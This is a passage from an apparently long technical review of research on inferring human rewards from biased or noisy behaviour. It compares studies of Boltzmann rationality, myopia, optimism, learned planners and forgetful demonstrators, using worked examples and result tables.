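The right-hand side is the expected total from taking the best action in s. Chan and colleagues create each biased demonstrator by changing one part of this calculation.

Illusion of control and optimism both replace the real dynamics T with false ones. People under an illusion of control overestimate their influence over chance events. Chan and colleagues represent this by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling:

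Tₙ(s′|s,a) = T(s′|s,a)ⁿ / Σₛ″ T(s″|s,a)ⁿ

When n is above 1, likely outcomes seem even more likely. If a bus is waiting on 80 per cent of mornings, a commuter with n = 3 believes it is waiting on 98 per cent of them. With n = 0.1, the commuter believes it is waiting on 53 per cent, which is closer to fatalism than to an illusion of control.

An optimist inflates the probability of good outcomes in particular:

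Tω(s′|s,a) ∝ T(s′|s,a) exp(ω(r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)))

The commuter's trip takes 15 minutes with a bus and 30 without one. With ω = 0.1, the commuter expects a bus on 95 per cent of mornings. With ω = −0.1, the commuter is a pessimist and expects one on 47 per cent. Unlike the shoppers' false belief, which came from an out-of-date notice, this one depends on what the person wants. Someone who didn't mind walking would be less optimistic about the same bus.

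The other biases leave the dynamics alone:

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Noise (the Boltzmann model) | Replaces the maximum over actions with an average that favours better actions, more strongly as β grows |
| Loss aversion | Replaces a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss r with −c log(1 + \|r\|) |
| Attention to peaks ("extremal" bias) | Replaces the sum r + γV with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
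| Myopia | Lowers γ, or stops after h rounds of the update |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replaces r + γV with (r + V)/(1 + kV) |

### What happens when the observer assumes noise

Chan and colleagues generated 20 small random worlds with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states each had a reward with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and then did exact Bayesian inference, so none of its errors came from approximation.

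They measure error by the log loss, −log P(θ\*|behaviour), where θ\* is the true reward. It is zero if the observer is certain of the right answer. An observer who ignores the behaviour and keeps a uniform prior over the 64 rewards has a log loss of log 64, or about 4.16.

An observer who assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 10 could do worse than that. Mistaking a bias for noise also affected the log loss far more than the type of bias did. Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a five-by-five grid of ice that has holes to avoid and two rewards to collect. A myopic demonstrator who plans up to four steps ahead doesn't notice the farther reward and goes to the nearer one. The Boltzmann observer takes this as evidence that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the farther one, or more.

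An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than the Boltzmann observer. Assuming the wrong kind of myopia still gave better inferences than assuming noise, whether the demonstrator looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the observer assumed a low discount factor, or the reverse. This is encouraging because nobody will ever know the exact parameters of a real person's bias. But in these tests the observer's equation was always either the demonstrator's own with a different parameter value or a closely related one.

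### How a bias can reveal more than perfect planning

In the random worlds, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than unbiased planning, provided the observer knew the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues had expected an unbiased demonstrator to be the easiest to learn from. The best setting was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the fatalistic n = 0.1 and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The comparison somewhat favours the biases, since it sets the best of several strengths against a single unbiased planner, but the gridworld produced the same pattern.

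The explanation is that a perfect planner may do the same thing whatever the reward. In one part of the icy grid, the unbiased demonstrator moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. The optimist heads for the larger one and thereby reveals which it is. We can measure this with the mutual information between the reward θ and the policy d(θ) that the planner d produces:

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ|d(θ))

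H(θ) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward, and H(θ|d(θ)) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the whole policy. No method of inference can lower the expected log loss by more than the difference between the two.

Chan and colleagues prove that this quantity can be zero for a perfect planner and as large as possible for a Boltzmann one. Suppose the observer knows that shop F is better than shop N but not by how much. A perfect shopper always goes to F, so the observer learns nothing about the size of the gap. A Boltzmann shopper occasionally goes to N, and an observer who knows β can calculate the gap from the exact frequency. But the proof assumes that the observer knows this frequency exactly. With β = 2, shoppers choose N about once in 400 trips if the gap is 3 and once in 3,000 if it is 4, so an observer might need to see a thousand trips to tell these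 gaps apart.

Someone who is still learning can also reveal more about their preferences than an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) gives an example in which a demonstrator prefers either apples or bananas and chooses between actions that sometimes produce the wrong fruit. If the actions don't affect which fruit appears, a demonstrator who knows this reveals nothing, but a learner who doesn't know it reveals the preference by repeating an action that happened to produce the preferred fruit and abandoning one that did not.

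Chan and colleagues' most realistic test was a driving simulator. A car has to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping close to a target speed, and the observer has to infer which of four possible levels describes how much the driver cares about speed. The simulated driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, makes the first move of that plan, then plans again. The table also includes results for a standard algorithm that returns one best-fitting reward. Its cosine similarity is 1 if the inferred weights are in the right proportions, and its normalised return is 1 if acting on them is as good as acting on the true weights.

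| Measure | Horizon of 3 steps | Horizon of 5 steps | Horizon of 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Normalised return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely possibilities, the prior has a log loss of log 4 ≈ 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged between the two cars however much speed mattered. The short-sighted drivers also merged when they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake when they cared a lot. The gain of 0.696 at horizon 3 is almost exactly log 2, the expected gain if two of the four possibilities lead to overtaking and two to merging. The gain of 0.562 at horizon 5 matches a split of one against three.

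The advantage of myopia therefore comes from one visible difference in behaviour, in one scenario with four possible rewards. The results in the last two rows also depend on a favourable start, because Chan and colleagues began the algorithm's search at the true weights. The researchers suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they did not test this with people.

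### Fitting β to the person

The Boltzmann model does better in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, where Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ask whether observers should estimate β for each person instead of assuming a standard value, usually 1. Their world is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the observer has to infer the value of each colour, given 1,000 candidate rewards. It can learn from demonstrations, comparisons between two finished routes, or emergency stops, in which the person decides where to halt a robot.

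In a calibration stage, the demonstrator gives five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, and the observer fits β to this feedback. The demonstrator then gives five more pieces on the unknown reward. The main measure is normalised regret, which is 0 if a policy based on the inferred reward earns as much as the best policy and 1 if it earns no more than random movement.

When the simulated errors really were Boltzmann noise, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 or 0.06 on average, and the observer did about as well as one who knew the true β. An observer using the standard β did much worse when the demonstrator was noisier than that value implied. Underestimating β increased regret only slightly.

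The shop example shows why overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it, which only slows the observer's learning. A shopper with the out-of-date notice chooses N, although F is 2 points better. Under the true reward, the Boltzmann model gives that choice a probability of 27 per cent at β = 0.5 and 12 per cent at β = 1. At β = 5 the probability is less than 0.005 per cent, so a single mistake practically rules out the true reward.

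Ghosal and colleagues also state that if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. For example, if a shopper always chooses F, the likelihood is highest for the largest gap the observer considers, whatever the real gap. Consistent with this, they found that setting β too low did cause larger errors when they measured the squared error in the reward instead of the regret.

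They also simulated myopia, extremal bias and optimism. Each biased demonstrator had Boltzmann noise with β = 1, so an observer using the standard β = 1 assumed the right amount of noise and was wrong only about the bias. Fitting β still reduced the regret for myopia and extremal bias. For a demonstrator with both biases, the regret was 0.37 with the standard β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors are about 0.1, so fitting β clearly helped here, but the difference between the fitted β and the perfect model could be due to chance.

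Elsewhere that gap was often large, and fitting β did not help at all for optimism. The best β varied more between rewards for an optimist than for a myopic demonstrator, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not carry over well to an unknown one. We would expect this of a false belief that depends on the reward. When optimism was strong, the Boltzmann model did not come close to matching the behaviour under any reward. Under extreme myopia, with a discount factor of 0.1, the model fitted well and β hardly varied, but inference still failed because nearly all the candidate rewards fitted equally well.

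Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The observer fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Fitting β lowered the regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest benefit (p = 0.0001) came when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the right β for each kind shows which one is more reliable.

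The 35 trials came from seven people, so they are not independent. The demonstrations were also difficult because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the player pressed a key. Many of the errors were probably slips of timing, the kind of mistake β describes best.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from β. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10, which probably amounts to assuming almost perfect choice, because small rewards add up to large differences in value when γ is 0.99. Ghosal and colleagues found this kind of overestimate the most harmful. Neither study made the comparison that would settle the matter, since Chan and colleagues did not fit β to their biased demonstrators and Ghosal and colleagues did not include an observer who ignores the feedback.

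The error measure also matters. Suppose N is worth 1, and the observer thinks F is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0.3. The true value of F is 3. Of ten shoppers who believe the old notice, two go to F.

| Assumed β | Probability the observer gives to the truth | Log loss | Average inferred value of F | Shop an assistant would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 1.65 | F |
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 | 1.2 | 1.11 | F |
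| 1 | 1 in 138,000 | 11.8 | 0.30 | N |
| 2 | 1 in 640 billion | 27.2 | 0.30 | N |
| 10 | 1 in 10⁶³ | 146.0 | 0.30 | N |

Setting β = 10 is more than ten times as bad as setting β = 1 when measured by log loss, but equally bad when measured by regret, because both lead to N. Log loss penalises unjustified confidence without limit, so a fixed, high β looks worse in Chan and colleagues' study than it would have in the other study.

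The table also suggests how fitting β helps. If these shoppers did a calibration task in which the observer knew the value of F, they would choose the worse shop most of the time, and the best-fitting β would be 0. The observer would then ignore their choices and rely on the prior, which happens to favour F. Fitting β can therefore help by making the observer learn less, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that it can be better not to learn at all. But this works only if the calibration task triggers the same bias. Calibrating on choices between N and the kiosk, which the notice does not affect, would give β = 2, and the assistant would send everyone to N.

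The type of feedback matters more for the remedy than for explaining the disagreement, because both studies report their main results on bias for demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a false belief about how actions work should affect demonstrations but not comparisons between finished routes, which require no prediction. Myopia can affect both. Fitting β improved inference from myopic comparisons, though over a narrower range of discount factors, and made no significant difference for emergency stops.

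### Adding flexibility to the noise

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fitting more than one number helps further, using simulated drivers who tend to overlook patches of ice. On ice, the car slips sideways with a probability of 0.4 and may hit a traffic cone or a parked car. The observer was given the rewards for reaching the goal and for collisions, and could explain the drivers' behaviour by fitting β, a rate of completely random choices, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones.

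Even with all four, it could not reproduce the drivers' behaviour. The drivers crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted policy mainly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Unlike in the shop example, an observer could tell from the misfit that something was wrong. When Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of attention instead, they could recover how strongly 1,000 simulated drivers tended to notice ice and cones. Biases about parked cars were harder to recover because even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually has to take them into account. Their method assumes that the observer knows the reward, and they have not yet tested it on human behaviour.

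Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, instead lets β vary with the state, written β(s), so that a person can be careful in some situations and careless in others. This model still cannot represent someone who usually takes the worse action in a given state.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. They trained language models on simulated preferences in which the cognitively biased answer won three times out of four. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the trained model gave the right answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. This fits the condition Schwarzer and colleagues cite, that the Boltzmann assumption is safe only if people choose the best option most often.

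Horter and colleagues then had another language model estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for those it rated as likely to be biased. Accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent because of the extra information about which choices to distrust. For the four types of bias that the judging model recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. The method also used 20 correctly labelled examples of each type of bias to reverse the judging model's estimates where they were consistently wrong.

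### Putting the noise on whole policies

The Boltzmann model treats each choice as an independent random draw. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that people tend to repeat the same mistake when they return to the same situation. Their example is a person who has taken a longer route to work four days in a row. An observer that knows the reward and assumes the Boltzmann model still expects the shorter route on the fifth day, because the earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

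Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person draws a whole policy at random and then keeps to it:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has a bad policy keeps following it. The formula also needs a starting distribution over policies, before any reward is taken into account. This distribution has a parameter α, and a low α favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

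Suppose route B is better than route A by 2 points a day, β is 1, and J is the expected reward for one day. The ordinary model gives A a probability of 12 per cent every day. With α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan use in most of their tests, the policy distribution gives A a probability of 20 per cent at first, 71 per cent after the person has taken it for one day, and 93 per cent after four days.

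The choice between the ordinary model and the policy distribution could greatly affect reward inference. Suppose the observer initially considers a 2-point preference for route A and a 2-point preference for route B equally likely. After the person takes A for four days, the ordinary model gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 that they prefer A. The policy distribution gives 6 to 1, and further days on A can never raise the odds above 7.4 to 1, which the ordinary model reaches after one day. Under the policy distribution, repeating a habit adds little evidence, so if the habit is a mistake, the observer leans toward the wrong preference but doesn't become certain of it.

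However, the policy distribution would not help with the misinformed shoppers. Each of them chose only once, and the distribution treats every new person as an independent draw, so an error that many people share would look like independent evidence from each of them.

Calculating the distribution exactly is impractical for all but tiny tasks, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers. Each list produces a different policy. They train the network to earn high rewards while keeping the policies varied. They then train a second network on simulated players to predict a person's next action from the actions so far. The method requires no human data, but the reward must be known.

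Laidlaw and Dragan first tested the policy distribution on simulated apple pickers who had a habitual way round an obstacle, and it predicted their movements better than the ordinary Boltzmann model did. The main test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In three kitchens, the ordinary model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution, which adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes, did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people. The ordinary model failed partly because players stood still most of the time. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those moments out, it did better, but still worse than the policy distribution.

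They also trained artificial partners for the game. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with the ordinary model, although a model imitating people took the place of the human player in this test. Surprisingly, giving the partner a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference.

The goal of the game was known in all these tests, so they do not show that the policy distribution leads to better inferred rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that it would, but leave the question to future work. They argue that if the ordinary model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour. This claim is too strong, because a model can predict action frequencies badly and still identify the best action.

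### Built-in biases and real people

The simulated demonstrators are simpler and more consistent than people. Each has only the one or two biases that the researcher adds, solves its altered equation completely, and keeps the same strength of bias throughout the task. The perfect observer in these studies has the same equation. Chan and colleagues accept that benefiting from a bias in this way requires a precise model of it, which nobody has for a real person. A result for ω = 3.16 also doesn't show whether anyone is that optimistic, so averaging the errors over the simulated biases would not estimate the error for people.

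*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a familiar bias like myopia may not have a fixed strength. The study analysed 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Its model combines several planners that share one reward but plan different distances ahead, and the weight on each planner depends on the situation. The model predicted 65 per cent of pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of drivers', compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes people plan over the whole future. Near another vehicle, the estimated planning depth fell for pedestrians but rose for drivers. A single horizon, like the one Chan and colleagues gave their simulated driver, would not capture either change.

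The predictions improved, but the inferred rewards changed only modestly. The correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not much lower than the 0.80 to 0.88 that Kim and colleagues found between repeated runs of their own method. The standard method's rewards may already have been about right, with its assumption about planning mainly making its predictions worse. But both methods could have made the same errors in inferring the rewards, and Kim and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the players' true rewards.

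## Simulation tests of learning a demonstrator's planning errors

Nobody can write down an equation for every human bias, so Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn both the demonstrator's planner and reward from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, and Shah and colleagues wanted to find out how few assumptions an observer could make.

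### What the observer assumes

Their main assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. The planner takes a map of the task and a reward function as inputs. If one planner has to account for behaviour in thousands of mazes, it cannot explain the behaviour in each maze separately. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that he could not state this assumption formally, since a planner that follows a different rule in every maze is still technically one planner. In practice, the assumption means using a single neural network for all the mazes and relying on the fact that such networks tend to favour simple rules.

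This does not rule out the sign-flipped planner, which could be the same in every maze. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. Filan pointed out that experimenters can arrange known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility.

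### A neural network that plans

Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a 2016 design that imitates the Bellman update on a grid. One layer calculates the value of each action in each square by adding the square's reward to a weighted sum of the neighbouring squares' values. The next layer keeps the highest action value for each square. The network repeats these two steps ten times, then turns the action values into a policy. The weights represent the dynamics, so a network with distorted weights plans as if moves had different effects.

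Every step is differentiable, which means that gradient descent can adjust any part of the calculation to reduce the error

L(θ, r₁, …, rₙ) = Σᵢ CE(πᵢ, f(wᵢ, rᵢ; θ))

Here wᵢ is the map of maze i, rᵢ is its reward function, πᵢ is the demonstrator's policy, and f(wᵢ, rᵢ; θ) is the policy of a network with weights θ. The cross-entropy CE is small when the network assigns high probability to the demonstrator's actions. Changing θ trains the planner, and changing the rᵢ infers the rewards.

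Algorithm 1 requires some known rewards:

1. In the mazes with known rewards, adjust θ until the network reproduces the demonstrator's policies.
2. In the other mazes, keep θ fixed and adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the policies there.

Algorithm 2 requires none, but relies on the demonstrator being close to optimal:

1. Generate random mazes and rewards, and compute the optimal policies.
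2. Train the network to reproduce those policies.
3. Keep the network fixed and make a first estimate of the rewards behind the real demonstrations.
4. Starting from these weights and rewards, adjust both together.

The assumption of near-optimality affects Algorithm 2 only through its starting point. Filan objected that the strength of the assumption then depends on incidental choices, such as how long training lasts. A penalty for moving away from the optimal network's weights would be easier to control. Shah agreed and said the starting point was simply the first idea he had tried.

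### How much of the reward each observer recovered

Shah and colleagues simulated six planners in random 14-by-14 grids with walls, seven squares with non-zero rewards, and moves that sometimes slipped sideways. One planner was optimal, one was myopic, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other two were hyperbolic discounters. The naive one did not foresee that a small reward near its route would tempt it, while the sophisticated one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. Each planner had a version that always took the action it thought best and a version with Boltzmann noise, for a total of 12 demonstrators.

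Each demonstrator provided 8,000 demonstrations. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of them came with their rewards, and the observer had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated optimal policies for initialization. Shah and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator, then used it to infer rewards. These networks had a fixed model of the demonstrator but used the same imperfect planner as the learning algorithms. The score is the share of the attainable reward that a perfect planner earns when it plans with the inferred reward. Shah told Filan that the score depends mostly on whether the network identifies the best square.

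The table gives the averages in separate columns for demonstrators with and without noise. The last row is for an exact planner that assumes near-perfect choice.

| Observer | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
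| Algorithm 2 (no rewards known) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without its optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning algorithms did better than either fixed assumption, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But most of the advantage seems to come from learning how noisy the demonstrator was rather than how it was biased. Five of the six noise-free demonstrators had a bias, and for them the network that assumed optimal choice did as well as the learning algorithms. It did worse only when the demonstrator was noisy. An observer that fitted β and ignored the biases might have gained much of the same advantage, but the study did not include one.

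The noisy hyperbolic discounters provided the clearest evidence that an algorithm had learned a bias. Algorithm 1 recovered 98.5 per cent of the reward for the naive discounter and 98.8 per cent for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 per cent for the network that assumed Boltzmann choice. Some of this gain may be due to noise, because steep discounting shrinks the differences in value between actions and so makes Boltzmann choices more random. Algorithm 2 did about as well as the Boltzmann network, at 75.8 and 77.0 per cent.

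These two demonstrators account for Algorithm 1's whole lead over Algorithm 2. Over the other ten, Algorithm 2 averaged 88.4 per cent and Algorithm 1 87.7 per cent. Shah and colleagues had expected known rewards to help much more, since they show directly what the demonstrator gets wrong. They think known rewards helped less than expected because Algorithm 1 did not start from an optimal network, although most of the demonstrators were close to optimal, but they did not test Algorithm 1 with that start.

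### Good predictions from useless rewards

Without its optimal start, Algorithm 2 recovered only 2.6 per cent of the reward for each of the 12 demonstrators. Shah explained to Filan that a planner pursuing a random reward would score about zero, because the true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero. The identical scores suggest that the inferred rewards led a perfect planner to do much the same thing whoever had given the demonstrations.

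Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards where they were, and tested how often each observer's planner and inferred reward together predicted the demonstrator's action. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator without noise:

| Observer | Share of reward recovered | Actions predicted correctly in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
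| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2 without its optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The observer that recovered the most reward predicted worst, and the one that recovered the least predicted best. When a network and its rewards are trained together from scratch, the rewards can mark the best square with any pattern of numbers that the network learns to decode. A perfect planner treats those numbers as the actual rewards, so it goes to the wrong place.

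Researchers often test a model on new situations to check that it has captured something real. The useless rewards passed that test because they were still paired with the planner that could interpret them. The problem appeared only when Shah and colleagues replaced the planner, as an assistant does when it tries to improve on a person's choices. Studies of real people, such as Kim and colleagues', can check only predictions, so they could miss this problem.

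Ties between actions may help explain why the exact planner predicts poorly. In many squares several actions are equally good, and a network may learn which of them the demonstrator tends to pick. This improves its predictions but gives no information about what the demonstrator wants.

### Whether approximate planning cancels the gain

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network to plan. To measure that loss, they replaced the network with an exact planner, a version of value iteration that uses a soft maximum so that gradient descent still works. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, about 11 percentage points more than Algorithm 1 or the network that assumed optimal choice.

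Eleven points is a substantial loss, but it is not far larger than the benefit. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the learning algorithms beat the Boltzmann network by 7 to 10 points and the network that assumed optimal choice by 19 to 23. They also beat the exact planner, which averaged only 71.9 per cent because it failed badly on some noisy demonstrators. It recovered 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator was the optimal planner with Boltzmann noise. The network that assumed optimal choice recovered 8.5 per cent from the same demonstrator, so the failure comes from assuming near-perfect choice and not from exact planning.

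A comparison with an exact planner that allows for Boltzmann noise would test the conclusion, but Shah and colleagues do not report one. Shah told Filan that anyone willing to assume Boltzmann choice would do better without the network. If exact planning added 11 percentage points to the Boltzmann network's 79.7 per cent, the result would be about 91 per cent, slightly above Algorithm 1. This is only a guess, but it suggests that the two approaches would have performed similarly.

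The tasks also left little room for learning a bias to help. The exact planner, which ignored every bias, still recovered between 96 and 99 per cent of the reward from four of the five noiseless biased demonstrators, and 87.5 per cent from the myopic one. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, so an observer who sees where it stops can do nearly as well as possible. Learning a bias should matter more in tasks where the bias changes the destination, as it does for the shoppers with the old notice.

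Part of the drop in performance may be due to the particular network. With ten rounds of updating, information about a reward spreads only about ten squares, while the shortest path between opposite corners of the grid is 26 moves even without walls. Shah acknowledged to Filan that the network's horizon was probably too short for optimal planning. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later extended the design to 5,000 layers and solved 100-by-100 mazes that need thousands of steps. Planners like this could make the approximation much better, but they would not remove the ambiguity that made Algorithm 2 fail without its optimal start.

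The amount of data is another obstacle. Each demonstration was a full policy, with an action for every open square. At least half the squares were open, so 8,000 demonstrations specified the demonstrator's action in at least 784,000 positions. The method can also learn from recorded trips, but no person could supply nearly that much information. It is also unclear whether people would show the same bias in all those tasks, since, as Shah and colleagues point out, they may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life.

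### Estimating a few named biases

A simpler approach is to write down an explicit model of how people go wrong and estimate only a few numbers in it. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, prefer this because nobody can read a person's biases from the weights of a learned planner. They divide the factors that determine behaviour into those the investigator fixes and those the method estimates. Ordinary reward inference fixes the planner and estimates the reward. In their main examples, the investigator instead specifies what the person ought to be pursuing, and the method estimates how the person falls short.

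Their model has three parameters. Flexibility does the same job as β. Adaptivity describes how readily a person accepts surprising changes of belief. Optimism, written o here, distorts the person's picture of how the world works. If σ₀(m) is the unbiased probability that m is the right model of the world, and K(m) is the value the person could expect if it were, the person acts on the probabilities

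σ(m) ∝ σ₀(m) exp(oK(m))

A neutral person has o = 0, and a positive o gives extra weight to models in which things turn out well. Chan and colleagues modelled optimism in a similar way.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the method on simulated doctors deciding whether a patient has a disease. A doctor loses 1 point for each test, earns 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. Each test is right 70 per cent of the time. If half of all patients have the disease, it is 84 per cent likely after two positive tests and 93 per cent likely after three. An unbiased doctor waits for three. One biased doctor is too optimistic, overreacts to the evidence and stops after two. Another reads the evidence correctly but has low adaptivity, and also stops after two.

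Standard Bayesian reward inference estimated that a wrong diagnosis mattered 2.70 times as much as a right one to the optimistic doctor and 2.60 times as much to the other, with margins of about 0.3. The true figure was 3.6 for both. The method therefore attributed the effects of two different biases to the same indifference to error. The bounded-rationality model distinguished the two doctors using 1,000 simulated cases.

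The comparison is not quite even, because that model started with the true reward, while standard inference had to estimate it. If neither had known the reward, it would have been hard to tell whether a doctor who stopped early was overreacting, disliked changing their mind, or cared less about mistakes. The experiment shows that an observer can distinguish two biases when the goal is known, which is easier than distinguishing a bias from a preference.

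Jarrett and colleagues also applied the model to records of when clinicians ordered brain scans for 1,626 patients being assessed for dementia. They set the penalty for a scan at 1 point and the value of becoming more than 90 per cent certain of the patient's condition at 2.5. The estimated optimism (the reciprocal of the parameter they report) was 0.26 for all patients, 0.0017 for those with a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, 0.0011 for women and 0.0004 for patients over 75. They note that the lower optimism fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

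These figures depend on the assumed reward. If clinicians value certainty more for older patients, a model that gives it the same value for all patients can fit the extra scans only as a difference in beliefs. A preference could then be mistaken for a false belief, which is the reverse of the error in the shop example.

Jarrett and colleagues describe their estimates as "as-if" interpretations of behaviour and make no claim about how clinicians actually think. They do require the model to predict well, and on held-out patients it did about as well as neural networks and standard reward inference, with a precision-recall score of 0.77 against 0.78 to 0.81 for the other methods (higher is better). A much lower score would have shown that the model had missed something, but this score cannot show that its explanation is right, because models with quite different explanations scored about the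 same.

### Demonstrators who forget

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people whose beliefs are wrong because their memory is poor. In its example, someone who has forgotten where they last used their phone checks several unlikely places for it. This seems irrational but makes sense given what the person remembers.

The simulated agent starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward by going to the arm of the T that has the same object. At every step, the agent forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. It infers its beliefs correctly from the remaining memories, then makes Boltzmann choices based on those beliefs. When it loses an old memory, it has to revise every belief that depended on that memory.

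The agent also accounts for its own forgetfulness when it plans. With θ = 0, it looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, it has only a 0.6³ ≈ 22 per cent chance of remembering a single sighting after three steps, so it stays to look several times. With θ = 0.7, it often forgets on the way and goes back to check. With θ = 1, looking doesn't help, so it guesses. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude from the repeated visits that the agent likes the room.

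To estimate θ, Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which keeps a set of candidate values for θ and, for each, many simulated versions of what the agent might remember. After each action, the filter does the following:

1. It applies one more round of forgetting to every simulated memory, at the candidate's rate.
2. It works out what the agent would believe with that memory.
3. It calculates how likely the observed action would be, given that belief.
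4. It gives more weight to the memories, and to the values of θ, that made the action likely.

An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of memories, whose number grows very quickly with time. Zhu and colleagues compute the best policy for each value of θ in advance, so the filter is fast enough to run while the agent is moving.

The simulations covered 11 values of θ from 0 to 1, with five random seeds for each. After 100 steps, the average estimate was off by only 0.0087. The error had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps and by 95 per cent after 78. Some values were hard to tell apart at first. For example, when the true θ was 0.4, the filter did not clearly favour 0.4 over 0.6 until later in the run.

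This accuracy depends on favourable conditions. The observer knew the maze, the reward and the exact way memories decay, and the true θ was always one of its 11 candidates. An extended version of the paper, *More Than Irrational* (2025), varies a temperature parameter that controls how random the agent's choices are, and finds that estimation is slower and less accurate at a temperature of 10 than at 5 or less. It attributes this to noisier behaviour, but its formula makes choices less random as temperature rises, so the cause is unclear.

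Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind the agent what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less, gave more of both kinds of help between 0.4 and 0.8, and mostly gave directions from 0.9 upwards, when the agent would forget a reminder at once. The simulated agent always believed reminders and followed directions whenever it was unsure enough, but real users may do neither. The results don't show how much the assistant's help improved the agent's success.

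### Flexible and structured models of error

The three studies solve different problems, so their numbers cannot be ranked against one another.

| | Shah and colleagues | Jarrett and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Inferred, with or without known examples | Fixed by the investigator | Known |
| What the observer learns about errors | All the weights of a neural network | Up to three numbers | One number, and what the agent remembers now |
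| Simulated data | 8,000 full policies | 1,000 diagnoses | 100 steps |
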